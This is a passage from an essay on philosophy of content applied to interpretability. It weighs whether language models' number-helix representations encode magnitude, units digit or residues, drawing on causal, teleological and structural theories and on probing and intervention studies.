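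Looking to the consumer does not fully settle a representation's content, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can describe the system that turns the frog towards its target as steering it towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. We can likewise describe a readout that produces the last digit of a sum as adding units digits, or as adding residues mod 2 and mod 5.

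### Four different problems

Discussions of indeterminate content often run several difficulties together. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes candidates at different points along a causal path from different properties of the same thing. Roche and Sober separate disjunction from distance in a similar way. For the helix it helps to distinguish four problems:

| Problem | Example from philosophy | Counterpart in the helix |
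|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | *Cow*, or *cow or dark-night horse* | 37, or *37 or a numeral misread as 37* |
| Coextension | Having three sides, or having three angles | The units digit, or parity with the residue mod 5 |
| Distance | A dog, or the dog's image on the retina | The number 37, or the string "37" |
| Multiplicity | *Small*, *dark* and *nutritious*, all at once | Magnitude and digits together |

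Suppose that in some contexts the vector for "87" lies where the vector for "37" usually does, and the model then treats the number as 37. We would call this a misreading. Someone else could say that this position means "37, or 87 in such contexts", in which case the model has made no mistake. So far, the problem is the same as in the example of the farmer's horse.

One difference is that a misreading can't happen at the start of the network. A transformer looks up each token's first vector in a fixed table, so "87" always gets the vector for "87". Errors can arise only after later layers have updated the vector, or in values that the model computes, such as sums. A more important difference is that 87 and 37 have the same units digit, the same parity and the same residue mod 5. If the relevant part of the vector encodes only the last digit, it contains no error. To call the case a misreading,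 we must already assume that the content includes more than the last digit, whereas we can see that the farmer made a mistake without settling what "cow" means in this much detail.

It is also less clear what standard a network fails to meet. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, points out that when an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, it is wrong by our standards. A theory of content needs the state to be wrong by the system's own standards. A language model learns to predict text, and some text contains wrong sums, so a wrong sum may not be an error by the model's own standards. One commenter on the dialogue suggests looking at further predictions. If a state that responds to a cow in the dark leads the observer to expect a horse when the light comes on, the state is mistaken. For the helix, the equivalent would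 be a model that is given "87" and predicts that the next number will be 38.

Artiga mentions a more artificial kind of disjunction, such as "mosquito or flying pig". We could define a variable that equals the units digit for every number below a million and 0 otherwise, and it would fit the helix just as well as the units digit does. Artiga follows Kim Sterelny in setting such cases aside, on the grounds that telling natural properties from contrived ones is a general problem, not one specific to theories of content.

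Coextension is harder because no error can separate the candidates. Philosophers often use the example of animals with hearts and animals with kidneys, which they assume to be the same animals. A detector could still respond to hearts and not kidneys, because the two organs do different things. The units digit and the pair of residues are more like having three sides and having three angles, which go together in every possible figure. No number can therefore distinguish the digit from the residues in the way that a pellet can show whether the frog's state tracks flies.

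Asymmetric dependence does not settle which variable the manifold encodes in this case. Adams and Aizawa discuss people who use one word for jadeite and nephrite at a time when nobody can tell the two minerals apart. If either mineral stopped triggering their idea of jade, the other would stop too. Because the dependence runs both ways, condition 2 fails for each mineral, and the theory assigns the idea neither content. The same happens with the units digit and the pair of residues, since we cannot break the manifold's link to one without breaking its link to the other.

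For triangles, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible replies. The first is that if the two properties have the same causal powers, they may be one property, which would leave nothing to settle. This reply is hard to apply to numbers, which have no causal powers. The second is that one idea contains the idea of a side and the other contains the idea of an angle. This reply carries over to networks rather well. A code for a pair of residues should have two parts that the readout can use separately, for instance to determine whether the number is odd from one part alone, whereas a code for a single digit need not have such parts. The two codes would then differ in how the network builds and uses the vehicle.

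### How far back along the chain?

When someone sees a dog, the dog and its image on the retina both cause the resulting brain state, so a causal theory of content has to explain why that state is about the dog rather than the image. Dretske (1986) gave the example of a bacterium that cannot survive in oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that guide it down into mud where there is little oxygen, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. This is an error if the magnets indicate oxygen-free water, but not if they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

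Dretske replied that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead. Similarly, a state that a model reaches from "37", "thirty-seven", "XXXVII" and "one less than 38" seems to represent more than a string of two characters. But Barry Loewer objected that learning ends when the animal dies, and by then the list is complete. The objection applies even more directly to a network, whose training ends on a particular day. It accepts inputs only up to a certain length, so its list of number expressions is enormous but finite.

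Solving the distance problem can also conflict with solving the disjunction problem. Suppose a state means whatever cause makes it most likely. If the token "37" produces a certain activation 90 percent of the time, "87" produces it 10 percent of the time, and the two are equally common, then "37 or 87" produces it 50 percent of the time. Under this rule the activation correctly means 37. A disjunction can never make a state more likely than its best part does, because the probability for the disjunction is an average of the probabilities for its parts.

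But someone who has counted 37 sheep might write the token "37" in 80 percent of cases and something vaguer in the rest. If the token produces the activation 90 percent of the time, and the activation almost never occurs without the token, then the 37 sheep produce it about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The rule therefore selects the token, and it selects the nearer cause in any chain of this kind.

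We could instead choose the candidate that is most likely given the state. This rule can favour a more distant cause if that cause is common enough. But "37 or 87" is never less likely than 37 alone, so the disjunction problem returns. Roche and Sober examined eight rules that use only probabilities, including these two, and 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distance problem, but none solved both. A probe works much like the second rule, since it estimates which value is likely given the activation. Their result is therefore a reason to look for evidence beyond decoding.

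Millikan's approach handles the distance problem better. Artiga explains this with neurons that direct a dragonfly towards its prey. The dragonfly feeds on the mosquito, not on the light that reaches its retina, so the consumer of the neurons' signals needs the mosquito. By the same reasoning, layers that add need the number, while layers that count the characters in "37" need the string. A model that does both may have a use for each, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models partly treat numbers as text.

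The match with perception fails in one important way, because a dog comes before its retinal image in the causal chain, while the number 37 isn't in the causal chain that includes the string "37".

### Restating causal theories for numbers

Numbers are abstract objects and do not cause anything. Causal theories already faced this problem, since it is equally hard to see how a mental plus sign could be causally connected to addition. Adams and Aizawa report that causal theorists usually respond by weakening their claim. They hold that the right causal connection is enough to give a state its meaning, but that other states, including those about mathematics, may get theirs in some other way.

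For neural networks, we can keep more of the causal approach by restating it in terms of variables, because the inputs that take a variable's values do cause activations. "Oddness causes the state" becomes "inputs that name odd numbers lead to this state, and would still do so if they differed in other respects". We can test this claim, and it doesn't require numbers themselves to cause anything.

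A problem with the restated theory is that it assumes the meaning of written numerals in order to explain what the activations mean. The function that takes "37" to the number 37 reflects a human convention, since in base 8 the same string names 31. As an explanation of how human thought gets its meaning in the first place, the theory would be circular. This is less worrying for a language model, because people had already given the text its meaning before the model learned from it. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use.

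Even so, the restated version of asymmetric dependence may give an unwelcome answer. Suppose a model responds to "thirty-seven" only through its machinery for "37". The state's link with the word then depends on its link with the digits, so the theory implies that the state means the digit string. Causal theories apply more easily to the manifold for character counts in a line of text, because the line contains that many characters and adding another changes the activation.

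### Can one state have several contents at once?

The simplest reply to the frog case is that the frog's state represents everything on the list. Artiga rejects this reply for the dragonfly. The content "small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito" is determinate, but no scientist would ascribe it to a neuron, and it explains nothing that a shorter description would not. A theory can be determinate and still terrible, as in Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state means *Today is Tuesday*.

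Multiplicity, where a vector has several contents at once, is logically different from disjunction. A vector that represents "37 or 87" is correct when either number is present, but one that represents "about 40, ending in 7, and odd" is incorrect if any part is wrong. So we cannot treat several simultaneous contents as a single content that is easy to satisfy.

The reply is also more attractive for the helix than for the dragonfly, whose neurons drive one activity, chasing prey. The helix has parts that lie in different directions, so a network could use one part to compare sizes and another to find the last digit. Whether the helix therefore has several contents depends on whether different readouts use the parts separately. If all the readouts use the whole vector in the same way, saying that it has several contents is no better than listing the mosquito's properties.

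### How philosophers of AI have taken up the problem

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a vector in a neural network represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in the vector's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vectors. They think philosophical theories can lead to better experiments, and point to Jacqueline Harding's criteria for testing claims about what a representation stands for and to theories that look for a structural match between a representation and its subject.

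Chalmers divides theories of content into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (how it affects later processing). Probes mostly test information, and interventions such as patching mostly test use. He thinks information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Use-based theories handle these concepts better but "often leave many indeterminacies", and many philosophers now combine the two approaches.

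For the helix, combining the information and use tests would rule out many candidates, because the first excludes variables that the activations do not track and the second excludes those that no readout needs. But the combination would keep both the units digit and the pair of residues, which pass the two tests equally well.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's argument to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models of different kinds become more alike internally because they all approximate the same reality. Researchers test this by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such agreement cannot establish what a state represents or which of its occurrences are errors. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more opportunities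 to agree by chance and that many of the reported effects disappear after correcting for this.

The argument also applies to number representations. The number vectors of many language models contain waves with the same periods, which is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model. But if a helix in one model fits both a digit and a pair of residues, matching helices in ten models also fit both, so their agreement doesn't show which one they encode. Landau and Keren recommend identifying which parts of the model carry content, what those parts do in its processing, and how they contribute to its successes and failures on particular tasks.

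The dialogue on misrepresentation describes a practical problem for anyone who uses probes. Suppose a vector represents horses, and the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse. A researcher who records what activates the vector will find horses and some cows, and may conclude that it stands for several unrelated things. Probes for numbers carry a similar risk. The researcher labels every activation with the number actually in the prompt, so if the model misreads 87 as 37, the mistake appears in the probe's training data as noise in the code.

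No philosophical theory yet offers a rule that researchers could simply apply to such cases. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan writes that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those we attribute to mental representations. Some defenders of teleological theories accept this indeterminacy for simple creatures. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in it, and David Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in any creature without separate beliefs and desires.

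## Can the shape of a manifold settle which variable it encodes?

A probe can decode the number of letters in a weekday's name from the circle of weekday activations as easily as it can decode the day itself. But the arrangement of the points fits the calendar much better. Monday, Friday and Sunday have six letters each, so they would sit at the same point if the arrangement followed letter count. On the circle, Friday is as far from Monday as any day. This suggests a stricter rule than decodability, which is that a manifold encodes the variable whose order, distances or cycles match its shape.

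### Representation by resemblance

Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. It pairs internal states with outside items so that relations among the states match relations among the items. On a road map, for example, each dot stands for a town, and two dots are close together when the towns are. Robert Cummins defended a theory based on structural correspondence in his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the approach to language models.

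The two relations can be of different kinds. When a rat is in a particular spot, certain cells in its hippocampus, called place cells, become active. Cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly, so the strength of a connection can represent how close two spots are, as distance does on a map. Several models of route planning assume that the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

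The approach suits numbers because it does not require them to cause anything. A row of points can mirror their order without causal contact. The approach can also distinguish the units digit from the pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5, which decoding could not do. If a network stored only a circle of period 10, the nearest neighbours of 7 would be 6 and 8. If it instead stored parity as −1 or 1, along with a circle of period 5 and radius 1, the nearest neighbours of 7 would be 1 and 3, because both are odd, like 7, and their residues mod 5 are next to its residue of 2.

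The number helix contains all three parts, so its distances add up contributions from each:

| Parts of the code | Digits nearest to 7 |
|---|---|
| Circle of period 10 | 6 and 8 |
| Parity and circle of period 5 | 1 and 3 |
| All three, at equal size | 1, 3, 5 and 9, all equally near |

The points nearest to 7 become 1 and 3 if we shrink the circle of period 10 slightly, and 6 and 8 if we make it more than a third larger than the others. The shape can therefore favour either variable or neither, depending on how strongly the network writes each component.

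### From order to distance

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* states the structural view mathematically. It defines a feature as a set of values with distances between them, then makes two assumptions about how a network arranges these values.

The first is that each value has its own point on the manifold and that the point moves continuously as the value changes. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the manifold then has the same topology as the feature. A stretch of time becomes a curve with two ends, a yearly cycle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

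The second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For two values a small distance *d* apart, the similarity *s* should fall with the square of that distance, so that *s* ≈ 1 − *kd*² for some positive constant *k*. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2*s*, which is then about 2*kd*². Taking the square root gives √(2*k*) × *d*. A short step on the manifold is therefore proportional to the step in the variable, and adding up many short steps gives:

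length along the manifold = √(2*k*) × length along the variable

This makes it possible to test between variables that put the points in the same order but space them differently. In GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999, taken after layer 7, the points lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years are further apart, and distances along the curve match differences in log(2019 − year) much better than they match the number of years between two dates, with a correlation of 0.99 for the logarithmic scale. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so this scale measures how long ago a year was at the model's release. On it, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

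The fit is impressive, but any other scale that stretched recent years by similar amounts would fit about as well. The method also needs a person to propose each distance, which would be hard for a feature such as emotion, according to the paper's discussion.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which part of the vector one measures. For colours and calendar dates, the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector. They found a plausible match only after reducing these vectors to their first few principal components, and the components they dropped often had clear structure too. This choice would decide the answer for the number helix, where the numbers form a line if we keep only the linear direction and a clock face if we keep only the plane of period 10.

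The paper also suggests a reason for manifolds to bend that has little to do with the structure of the variable. The next layer can easily compute weighted sums of a vector's entries, so if it needs *z*, *z*² and *z*³, the network can make all three available by running the curve for *z* through extra dimensions. The helix might likewise be a number line that the network has coiled so that later layers can get the last digit from a weighted sum. On that reading, the helix encodes the number and the circles make the number easier to use, but the shape is the same on either reading.

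### What a repeating pattern shows

As we saw, a linear probe can recover the last digit only if there is a peak at period 10. The peak does not guarantee success, because it measures only one of the two kinds of scatter that matter. Between-class scatter is the spread of the class averages around the overall average. Within-class scatter is the spread of the members of each class around their own average.

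Parity gives a small example. Imagine two networks that each place the numbers 0 to 5 on a line:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in network A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Position in network B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, the average odd number lies exactly 1 above the average even number, so the between-class scatter is the same (0.25, as a variance). The within-class scatter is about 0.007 in network A and 16.7 in network B. A cut at 0.6 separates odd from even perfectly in A. In B the two classes alternate along the line, so the best single cut classifies four of the six numbers correctly, and its accuracy would fall towards one half with more numbers.

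Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at a period and its harmonics equals the between-class scatter multiplied by the number of vectors. The power at period 2 is therefore 1.5 in both networks, so we cannot tell from the height of that peak that only one of them separates the classes. The within-class scatter appears in the rest of the spectrum, where the power adds up to 0.04 in network A and 100 in network B.

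In a space with many dimensions, the direction of the scatter also matters, but the spectrum omits it because it sums the power over all dimensions. Suppose network B had a second coordinate with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. A linear probe could subtract five times this coordinate from the position and recover parity exactly. Within-class scatter interferes with a probe only when it covers the directions that separate the classes, so a good probe uses the direction with the most between-class scatter relative to within-class scatter.

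This explains why linear probes failed on the LSTM despite its larger peak at period 10. On the probe scale κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes on the transformer's embeddings scored 96 for parity and 85 for the residue mod 10, while probes on the LSTM's scored near chance on both. Along the best direction, the LSTM's ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundredth of the transformer's. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to its input as in a transformer, κ rose to 85 for parity and 39 for the residue mod 10.

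The spectrum of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles this one, and the peaks remain in a transformer trained on text whose numbers are drawn at random in the same proportions. So the waves may reflect how common a number is rather than any arithmetical variable.

Linear separability is better evidence than a peak that a manifold encodes a variable, but more variables pass this test than the number helix suggests. A linear probe can recover the residue mod 3 from Llama-3-8B's embeddings almost perfectly, with a κ of 99.8. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, κ is 84 for the residue mod 7 and 92 for the residue mod 9. None of these residues would be linearly separable in an exact helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the embeddings contain cycles that the fitted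 formula leaves out. If linear separability were enough to show encoding, DeepSeek-V3's embeddings would encode the residue mod 7 even if no later layer used it.

### Size, digits or spelling?

We can also compare all the distances between numbers at once instead of looking for cycles. Cacioli did this with representational similarity analysis, using the 325 pairs formed by 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. He measured the distance between the two vectors in each pair and checked whether the pairs, ranked by distance, fell in the order that a hypothesis predicts. For example, 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 90 and 100 if the scale is linear, but much further apart than 90 and 100 if it is logarithmic.

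The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear scale in all sixteen layers of the main analysis, which covered the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and of Mistral-7B-Instruct. This held whether Cacioli measured angles or straight-line distances. In the best-fitting Llama layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in the distances, while the linear scale explained 14 to 32 percent. In a separate comparison, the logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the distance structure, and the digit count accounted for 8 to 15 percent.

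Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but subordinate to magnitude. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because digit count is 2 for both 37 and 82 and so does not test whether the model encodes the individual digits. The test numbers also make an encoding of the last digit harder to detect. Sixteen of the 26 end in 0, so the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 put all sixteen in the same place. In 120 of the 325 pairs, both numbers end in 0, so these circles cannot affect the distance between them. Cacioli planned to look for waves in whatever the simple scales left unexplained only if those scales fitted badly, which they never did.

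Consecutive numbers might have given a different impression. On an idealised helix with circles of radius 1 and no linear part, 37 is about four times as far from 38 as from 47. The study is good evidence that these models compress magnitude, but much weaker evidence on whether magnitude matters more than the last digit. Cacioli also notes that other smooth compressions would produce similar results, so the distances do not show that the model stores a logarithm specifically.

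The layers with the clearest geometry did not have the most effect on the models' answers. Cacioli asked the models whether, for example, "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, and pushed their activations along the direction that best tracked magnitude. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, this changed the answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as pushes in random directions did. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The two ratios were much closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3. Even in Llama's layer 5, the average shift was under three percentage points.

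The late layers may still use magnitude in a way that shifting activations along one straight direction cannot reveal, or the model may already have made the comparison in earlier layers. In either case, the strength of a geometric pattern does not reliably show where the model uses it.

Durations and lengths raise the same doubt. The vectors for expressions such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours" also had logarithmic spacing, but both models performed at chance at picking the greater of two durations or lengths. Equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar vectors than unequal quantities in the same unit. The failures may therefore come from converting units, and they suggest that the vectors represent something closer to the expression than to the duration itself.

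*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found an even stronger influence of spelling in 24 models that turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. In two widely used ones, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The rank correlation between physical distance and distance in the models' spaces averaged only 0.36, and the best model reached 0.50. A linear probe that could give more weight to useful directions hardly helped, so the poor results are not simply due to cosine similarity obscuring a good measure of quantity.

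Marjieh and colleagues measured the balance between size and spelling directly. They asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with two distances. One is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one numeral into the other. The other is a logarithmic distance, which for positive numbers is essentially 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The two can disagree sharply:

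| Pair | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |

Together, the two distances explained 73 percent of the variance in the ratings on average. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent, and edit distance alone explained 21 percent. These two shares add up to more than 73 percent because numbers of similar size often share digits.

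The researchers then wrote each number inside "int()" or "str()", which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or as text. Logarithmic distance explained 65 percent with the integer marker and 41 percent with the text marker, while edit distance explained 16 percent and 31 percent. Unfamiliar notation had a larger effect. When Llama-3.1-70B rated numerals in base 4, the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78 to 34 percent, and the share explained by edit distance rose from 11 to 37 percent.

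The ratings are outputs, so they do not directly describe the shape of an activation manifold. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also trained probes on layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last position of the prompt. One probe's predictions correlated with logarithmic distance at 0.92, and another's correlated with edit distance at 0.65. The model has processed both numbers by that position, so the activations there contain information about a comparison and do not show where a single number, such as 37, lies on a curve of numbers.

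Spelling also influences choices that depend on quantity. The researchers asked models whether a test tube with a concentration of 685 or 791 parts per million was closest to 785. The correct answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit questions like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the similar numeral 37 percent of the time, and GPT-4o almost never did.

### Do these results conflict?

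The studies examine different objects and ask different things of them:

| Study | Where it looks | What it measures | Variable it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Mainly input embeddings | Linear separation of classes | Residues mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| Cacioli | Mainly the later half of the layers | Distances between 26 numbers | Logarithmic magnitude |
| Marjieh and colleagues | Outputs, and layer 25 of one model | Similarity of two numbers | Magnitude mixed with spelling |
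| Opitz and Michail | Final vectors of text-embedding models | Similarity of two measurements | Spelling |

Most of these findings could be true of a single model. An overall distance adds up the contributions of every component, so the largest ones dominate it, but a probe can detect a weak component even when others are much larger. If a vector had a strong logarithmic part and a weak wave of period 10, Cacioli's method would therefore indicate a magnitude code, while a probe for the last digit would indicate a digit code.

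Location in the network also matters. The embedding of "37" is the same in every prompt, so the words "int" and "str" cannot change it. The shift that Marjieh and colleagues observed must arise later, either because context changes the vectors for the numbers or because the readout weights their parts differently.

The results do conflict if each is meant to identify the one variable the manifold encodes. Geometry alone gives no reason to choose the component that contributes most to the distances between activations over a smaller one that a probe can isolate. A small component may be the only one that matters for a given task.

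### Newman's objection

The structural view also faces an older objection. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that we can know the structure of the external world but nothing about its intrinsic qualities. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only the world's structure would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between two members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For instance, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. If four people each know exactly two of the others, the lines form a ring, and the group has a cyclical structure even if the people aren't standing in a circle.

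But some relation with the required structure always exists if there are enough items. If we shuffle the labels of the vectors for 0 to 99 at random and call two vectors "adjacent" when their new labels are consecutive, the vectors have exactly the structure of the number line under this relation. So when we learn that some relation among the vectors has this structure, we learn only that there are a hundred of them. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that if we could make only claims of this kind about the external world, experience could discover only how many items it contains.

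The freedom to choose any relation causes the same trouble here as the freedom to choose any decoder did earlier.

Newman's argument still allows important claims about the structure that a specified relation produces. Cacioli specified the cosine and straight-line distances between vectors before looking at the data, and a shuffled set of vectors would have failed the test. But we still need a reason to care about those distances rather than adjacency under the shuffled labels. One could insist that only real relations count, not invented ones. Newman expected this reply and thought its defenders would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, a distinction that is harder to justify.

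With a neural network, we can appeal to what the later layers do. *Neural Representations Unobserved*, a philosophical paper about the brain, sets aside unnatural mappings because a nervous system probably could not exploit them. Williams gives an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some pattern in the environment, the shades would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. In a transformer, later layers compute weighted sums and dot products, so they can easily respond to a position along a direction. They could respond to the shuffled adjacency only if training had given them something like a table of the new labels.

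This reply rules out arbitrary relations, but it does not show that ordinary distance is the right one. Suppose we multiply by ten everything that a network writes in one direction of activation space, and divide by ten the weights that read from that direction. Later layers then receive the same inputs, so the network's behaviour does not change. But the distances between its vectors do change, and the nearest neighbours of 7 can change too. Real transformers rescale their vectors between layers, so this is not exact for them, but it shows that raw distances can change without affecting how the network uses the vectors. The heights of Fourier peaks can also change. Linear separability is unaffected by the stretching, so it is more reliable geometric evidence.

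*Neural Representations Unobserved* also argues that the content of a structural representation cannot be disjunctive or indeterminate, because each part of the vehicle corresponds to exactly one part of the target. That is true once someone has fixed the target and how its parts pair with the vehicle's. But the weekday circle corresponds equally well to the days and to a seven-step cycle with no dates attached, and it still matches the calendar if we shift every label by one day.

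Williams therefore adds two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the model's success at its task must depend on how well that relation matches the outside structure. The second condition excludes coincidental matches. If distances in a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, the match would not explain how the frog catches flies, even if the frog's brain were sensitive to its own internal distances.

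Word statistics are a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. A model's vectors for colour words may match the similarities between colours only because the statistics of the words match them too, so the model may be using just the statistics. To find out, Williams proposes altering the activations so that they mirror one structure more closely without matching the other any better, and then checking which change helps the model more. This test, too, is possible only where the structures differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but the country may appear more often with Sydney in texts. For numbers, one could move the vector for 200 towards 199, its neighbour in size, or towards 100, its neighbour in spelling, and see which tasks improve. The units digit and the pair of residues would be harder to compare, because the same digits carry both labels and only the way the readout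 uses the components could favour one of them.

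## Can a model's errors and interventions on its activations settle the variable?

A network's later layers respond to only some of the information in an activation. On one natural view, a manifold encodes whichever variable those layers use. We can look for that variable in the model's mistakes, which should look like mistakes about it, and in what happens when a researcher changes an activation and runs the rest of the network.

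### Information, use and misrepresentation

Jacqueline Harding turned this view into three criteria in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). When a model performs a task, a pattern of activations represents a property only if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the model uses that information to perform the task;
3. the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

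Probes test the first criterion, which magnitude, parity and the units digit all meet on the number helix. The other two criteria are more demanding. If the helix represents the units digit during addition, changing the digit information should change the sum. The model should also be able to put 37 where 38 normally goes on the helix, and it should then give the correct answer for 38.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adapts the criteria to beliefs, for which it treats the third as redundant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two broader objections. The first is that the criteria refer to a task, so the same activations might represent the units digit during addition but not during a comparison of sizes. This makes claims about representation less general and less explanatory. The second is that Harding wants correct representations to explain a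 model's successes and misrepresentations to explain its failures, but neither does so alone. For example, a model with a perfect vector for 37 can still add badly, and a model that mistakes 37 for 38 will still correctly judge it smaller than 82. The paper therefore leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria. Errors are still useful evidence, because we would expect different errors depending on which variable the model encodes.

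### Wrong by ten or a hundred

Levy and Geva first studied the errors that Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For example, if the correct total was 833, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. GPT-4o, a stronger model, showed a similar pattern when adding twenty numbers.

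They also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It got 6 percent wrong when the units differed, 3 percent when the tens differed and 8 percent when the hundreds differed. The model therefore confused numbers a hundred apart slightly more often than consecutive ones. If it compared numbers on a noisy scale of magnitude, it should confuse 121 with 122 much more easily than with 221.

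Levy and Geva infer that the model handles each decimal digit separately, and they suggest that this would make it less sensitive to small errors. If a model stores 120 as a position on a scale, a 1 percent error turns it into 121. On a circle of ten digits, the same relative error is too small to reach the next digit, so the model can correct it.

The errors are good evidence against a single noisy scale. They are weaker evidence about how the model represents the input numbers, because the mistake can happen during the addition. If a model adds column by column and fails to carry a 1 from the units, its answer is too low by exactly 10, even if it represented every digit correctly.

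Errors might also help show whether a model encodes the units digit or the pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5. No single mistake can distinguish the two codes, but they should make different mistakes common. If the model places the ten digits on a circle, a small error turns 7 into 6 or 8. If it encodes the two residues separately, parity could be wrong while the residue mod 5 stayed correct, which would turn 7 into 2. A model that used the pair should therefore be off by 5 more often than a model that used the circle. Levy and Geva classify errors by which decimal digit is wrong, so their results don't test this prediction.

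### Changing a single digit

Levy and Geva also used probes to find evidence that the model encodes digits. Circular probes recovered each decimal digit in over 90 percent of cases but the whole value in under 1 percent. In most other bases, accuracy did not exceed 20 percent. It was comparatively high in base 5, perhaps because a number's last base-5 digit is its residue mod 5.

To test whether Llama uses the digits, researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. After layer 3, they reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe, which moves that digit to the opposite side of its circle, five places away. If Llama uses the digits, doing this to the tens digit of 375 should make it answer 325.

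| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counts as close if it misses the target by no more than about one step of the digit in question. This is generous for the hundreds digit, where a step is 100 and up to a fifth of the numbers below 1,000 count as close. For the tens digit, a step is 10 and only about 2 percent of those numbers count as close, so a 50 percent success rate is impressive.

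Interventions on the digit circles also produced the exact intended answer much more often than the baselines. Putting in a random number would give that answer 0.1 percent of the time. Moving the activation along a straight magnitude direction, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed, did so in less than 1 percent of cases. So the digit circles affect the output, and more precisely than the straight direction does.

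The intervention still fails to produce the exact number at least 85 percent of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information has already moved to later positions by layer 3. If there are other representations, one part of the edited vector indicates 325 while the rest still indicates 375, and the readout may be a compromise between the two.

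### Does the variable change with the task?

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole vector for a number instead of one digit. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 that answers 80.5 percent of their two-number additions correctly. For each test they took a prompt such as "37 + 48", changed the first number, and replaced the new number's vector with an artificial vector for 37. They then measured how much this raised the logit for the original answer, 85. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

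The artificial vectors came from several descriptions of the number vectors, so the test shows how much of the useful information each description keeps. The first description was the helix, with its straight part and four circles, and the second was the circles alone. The third was a polynomial with the terms *a*, *a*² and so on up to *a*⁹. This is a smooth curve with at most eight turning points, so it can follow magnitude but cannot rise and fall once every ten numbers. The fourth kept only the first nine principal components of the vectors. Patching in the full activation served as the comparison for all four. The table gives each description's average effect at the best layer.

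| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
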